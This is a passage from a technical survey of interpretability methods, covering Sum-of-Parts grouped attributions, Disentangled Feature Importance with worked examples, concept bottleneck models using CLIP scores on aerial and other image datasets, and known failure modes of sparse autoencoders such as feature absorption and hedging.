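On photographs, Sum-of-Parts makes about half as many errors as BagNet, which adds up scores from fixed patches, but nearly three times as many as its own backbone. That backbone is a vision transformer, while BagNet is based on an older convolutional network, so flexible groups may not explain the whole improvement over BagNet. On the reading questions, Sum-of-Parts performs much closer to its backbone, but a single group chosen by another attribution method does equally well.

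Accuracy stops improving at about five groups, and using only two raises the error on photographs by 6 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a few large groups. In a standard vision transformer with 196 patches, each of five groups would contain about 39 patches.

One danger is that the generator could recognise the object itself and encode the label in the shape of the groups. To check, You et al. trained a network to predict the label from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for masks from one of the other methods. The groups also overlapped more with the labelled objects than did those of any other method tested.

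Sum-of-Parts makes its predictions by running the backbone on mostly blank images, so its explanation describes its own computation exactly. The explanation doesn't show how the backbone would process the complete image. It also doesn't explain how the prediction for each group is made, because a full transformer produces that prediction and can use any interaction between the patches in the group.

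Explaining groups can still be useful when people recognise what is in a group. You et al. worked with cosmologists on a network that estimated two physical constants from maps of matter in the universe. Groups covering empty regions had an average weight of 51% in the estimates of one constant and 42% in those of the other. These weights indicate which regions the network relied on, but not which property of the empty regions it used.

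### Replacing correlated features with independent ones

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) starts with the case of two identical features. Retraining without one of them makes no difference, because the other remains, so each gets zero importance. Zero is the right answer for someone deciding which measurements to collect, but not for someone who wants to know which ones contain information about the target.

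Their method has three steps. It maps the features to new variables that are independent, measures how much of the target's predictable variance involves each variable, and passes this importance back to the original features. A feature's score is the sum, over the new variables, of

importance of the variable × (change in the feature per unit change in the variable)²

averaged over the data if the sensitivity varies.

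The earlier example of the model f = x₁, with two standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, shows how this works. Suppose the target also equals x₁. The features can be written as

x₁ = 0.894z₁ + 0.447z₂

x₂ = 0.447z₁ + 0.894z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent. Squaring the coefficients in the first equation gives z₁ an importance of 0.8 and z₂ an importance of 0.2. The score of x₁ is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and that of x₂ is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The two scores add up to the target's variance, and x₂ gets credit because it shares information with x₁.

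But many other pairs of independent variables describe the same data, and the scores depend on which pair we choose:

| Independent variables | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ above | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| x₁, and the part of x₂ that x₁ can't predict | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| x₂, and the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict | 0.54 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the feature the model ignores gets the higher score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that each choice defines a different quantity, and they fix theirs in advance. Their default matches the first row for normal features, apart from a smoothing term. So the disagreement in earlier sections over how to divide shared credit becomes a disagreement over which independent variables to use.

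The scores also need not be shares of a total. When two features are identical, Du and colleagues choose new variables that give each feature all of the target's predictable variance. Each interaction also counts in full for every new variable involved, so the scores can add up to more than the variance.

The method avoids retraining for every feature and provides confidence intervals under certain smoothness conditions. Applying it to photographs would require a map that turns thousands of pixels into independent features. That is much harder than removing the correlations between pixels, because the wave patterns that make up an image are almost uncorrelated but still dependent.

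### Curves for named concepts

The independent variables in that method are only an intermediate step, so people don't need to understand them. Concept bottleneck models instead use new features that people can understand. They score an image for named concepts, such as "beak", and then predict the label from those scores alone. The additive model of bird attributes described earlier works in a similar way.

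*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* gets the scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a phrase. Boosted trees predict each label from these scores, and the TreeHFD algorithm turns the trees into one curve per concept. The method keeps the concepts with the most important curves and retrains the model on them.

The comparison below is with linear models that use the same list of concepts. Every label counts equally in the accuracies, and the number of concepts is an average per label.

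| Dataset | Linear, 3 concepts | Curves, 3 concepts | Linear, 5 concepts | Curves, 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (10 types of land) | 74.2% | 81.2% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| RESISC (45 aerial scenes) | 67.3% | 81.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| xView (vehicles, aircraft, boats) | 68.9% | 87.1% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 29.4% | 31.8% | 44.1% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 27.5% | 55.4% | 41.2% | 60.5% |

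Many of the curves are nearly flat at first, rise or fall sharply around a threshold, then flatten out again, as one would expect if CLIP's score indicates whether a concept is present. A straight line fits this shape poorly. With ten concepts per label, the linear models do nearly as well as the models with curves on the aerial images and slightly better on RESISC. They also do better on the birds, where there are only about 30 images per species.

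The same method can imitate an object detector. In xView, some cars are only a few pixels across, so the concepts also describe the surroundings. For one car, the strongest evidence was the road around it and a "white blurry shape on darker background". With five concepts per label, linear models explained 40% to 52% of the variance in the detector's scores. The curves explained 65% to 76%, depending on the label, which leaves 24% to 35% unexplained.

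### Are concepts less dependent than pixels?

Concepts are still dependent. Road markings and slip roads, for example, often appear in the same photograph. But concepts form far fewer pairs than pixels do: the 73 concepts for xView form 2,628, whereas a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels has about 42 million. People can also often understand why two concepts occur together, which is rarely possible for two pixels.

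Dependence is still a problem if the additive model has the wrong shape. When a straight line fits the effect of a relevant concept poorly, correlated but irrelevant concepts can compensate for part of the error. In one linear model with ten concepts per label, "horse's foot" and "feline" counted as evidence for a frog, and in another, street lights and road signs did so for a sea or lake.

To measure this, the researchers added irrelevant concepts whose scores mixed the original scores with noise. With five concepts per label on EuroSAT, half of the concepts the linear model selected were irrelevant, compared with none for the curves. The linear model's share was 72% on both ImageNet and the bird dataset, but the curves' share was 3.8% on ImageNet and 24% on the bird dataset.

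These results are supported by a theorem that a concept gets no term if the other concepts already contain all its information about the label, under the same box-like conditions on the data as earlier decompositions. In practice the terms are estimates, which may be why the method still makes mistakes on datasets with few images per label.

Even with the right concepts, the scores may not measure what the concepts' names suggest. CLIP's score for "slip roads" depends on the whole image and may contain information about the label that has nothing to do with slip roads. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't prevent this.

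The experiments use only one curve per concept, without interactions. The paper suggests adding a new concept for the combination when concepts interact. For example, if yellow things and beaks matter only together, "yellow beak" could have its own curve. But an image with a yellow beak always contains a beak, so the new concept reduces the interaction but adds dependence between concepts.

### Features found inside the network

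Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for suitable features in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder has many units, each with its own direction in the space of activations. It approximates every activation as a sum of the directions of a few active units. Researchers hope each unit will correspond to one feature that the network represents, such as "this word starts with S".

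This is an additive model of the activations, and it can be ambiguous in the same way as a GAM with dependent features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies features where one always implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so its activation contains a direction for "starts with S", a, plus a direction for the word itself, b. An autoencoder can reconstruct a + b exactly with one unit for a and another for b, or with a single unit for a + b that leaves the "starts with S" unit inactive. Training rewards using fewer units, so it favours the single unit.

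They found this in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One unit seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not respond to "short". A unit for "short" had absorbed part of the S direction, and once that part was removed, the unit no longer strongly influenced how the model spelled the word. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. But in a toy problem with four independent features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly.

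Absorption becomes more common as autoencoders get larger. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem that affects autoencoders with too few units. Suppose an autoencoder has only one unit for two features with perpendicular directions of length 1. As in one of the paper's toy problems, the first feature occurs alone in 30% of cases and with the second in 10%. If the unit points exactly along the first direction, it misses the second feature in 10% of cases, and the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the second direction reduces the error to 0.07. The best unit for reconstruction is therefore a mixture of the two features.

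Negatively correlated features cause a similar problem, with part of one direction subtracted from the other. When the toy autoencoder had enough units for all the features, it separated them even though they were correlated. For language models, nobody knows how many units would be enough.

To look for such mixing in real models, the same researchers added 64 units to trained autoencoders and continued the training. The old units should then lose any parts of features that the new units came to represent. The old units moved in the expected directions by more than chance would explain. The effect was largest in small autoencoders but was still present with 65,536 units.

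*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The activations are built as sums of these features, so interactions can't cause any failure. None of the five types of autoencoder was perfect. The type whose units best matched the true features reconstructed the activations poorly, while another reconstructed them well without learning the features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the units are right, just as a GAM's accuracy is weak evidence for its curves when features are dependent.

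Sparse autoencoders can also miss features that are independent of each other. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on independent artificial features, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance in the activations.

Even if an autoencoder recovered every feature, it would only show that the activations are sums of those features. Later layers can combine the features in any way they have learned, so a feature with a clear meaning may still have no fixed effect on the output.
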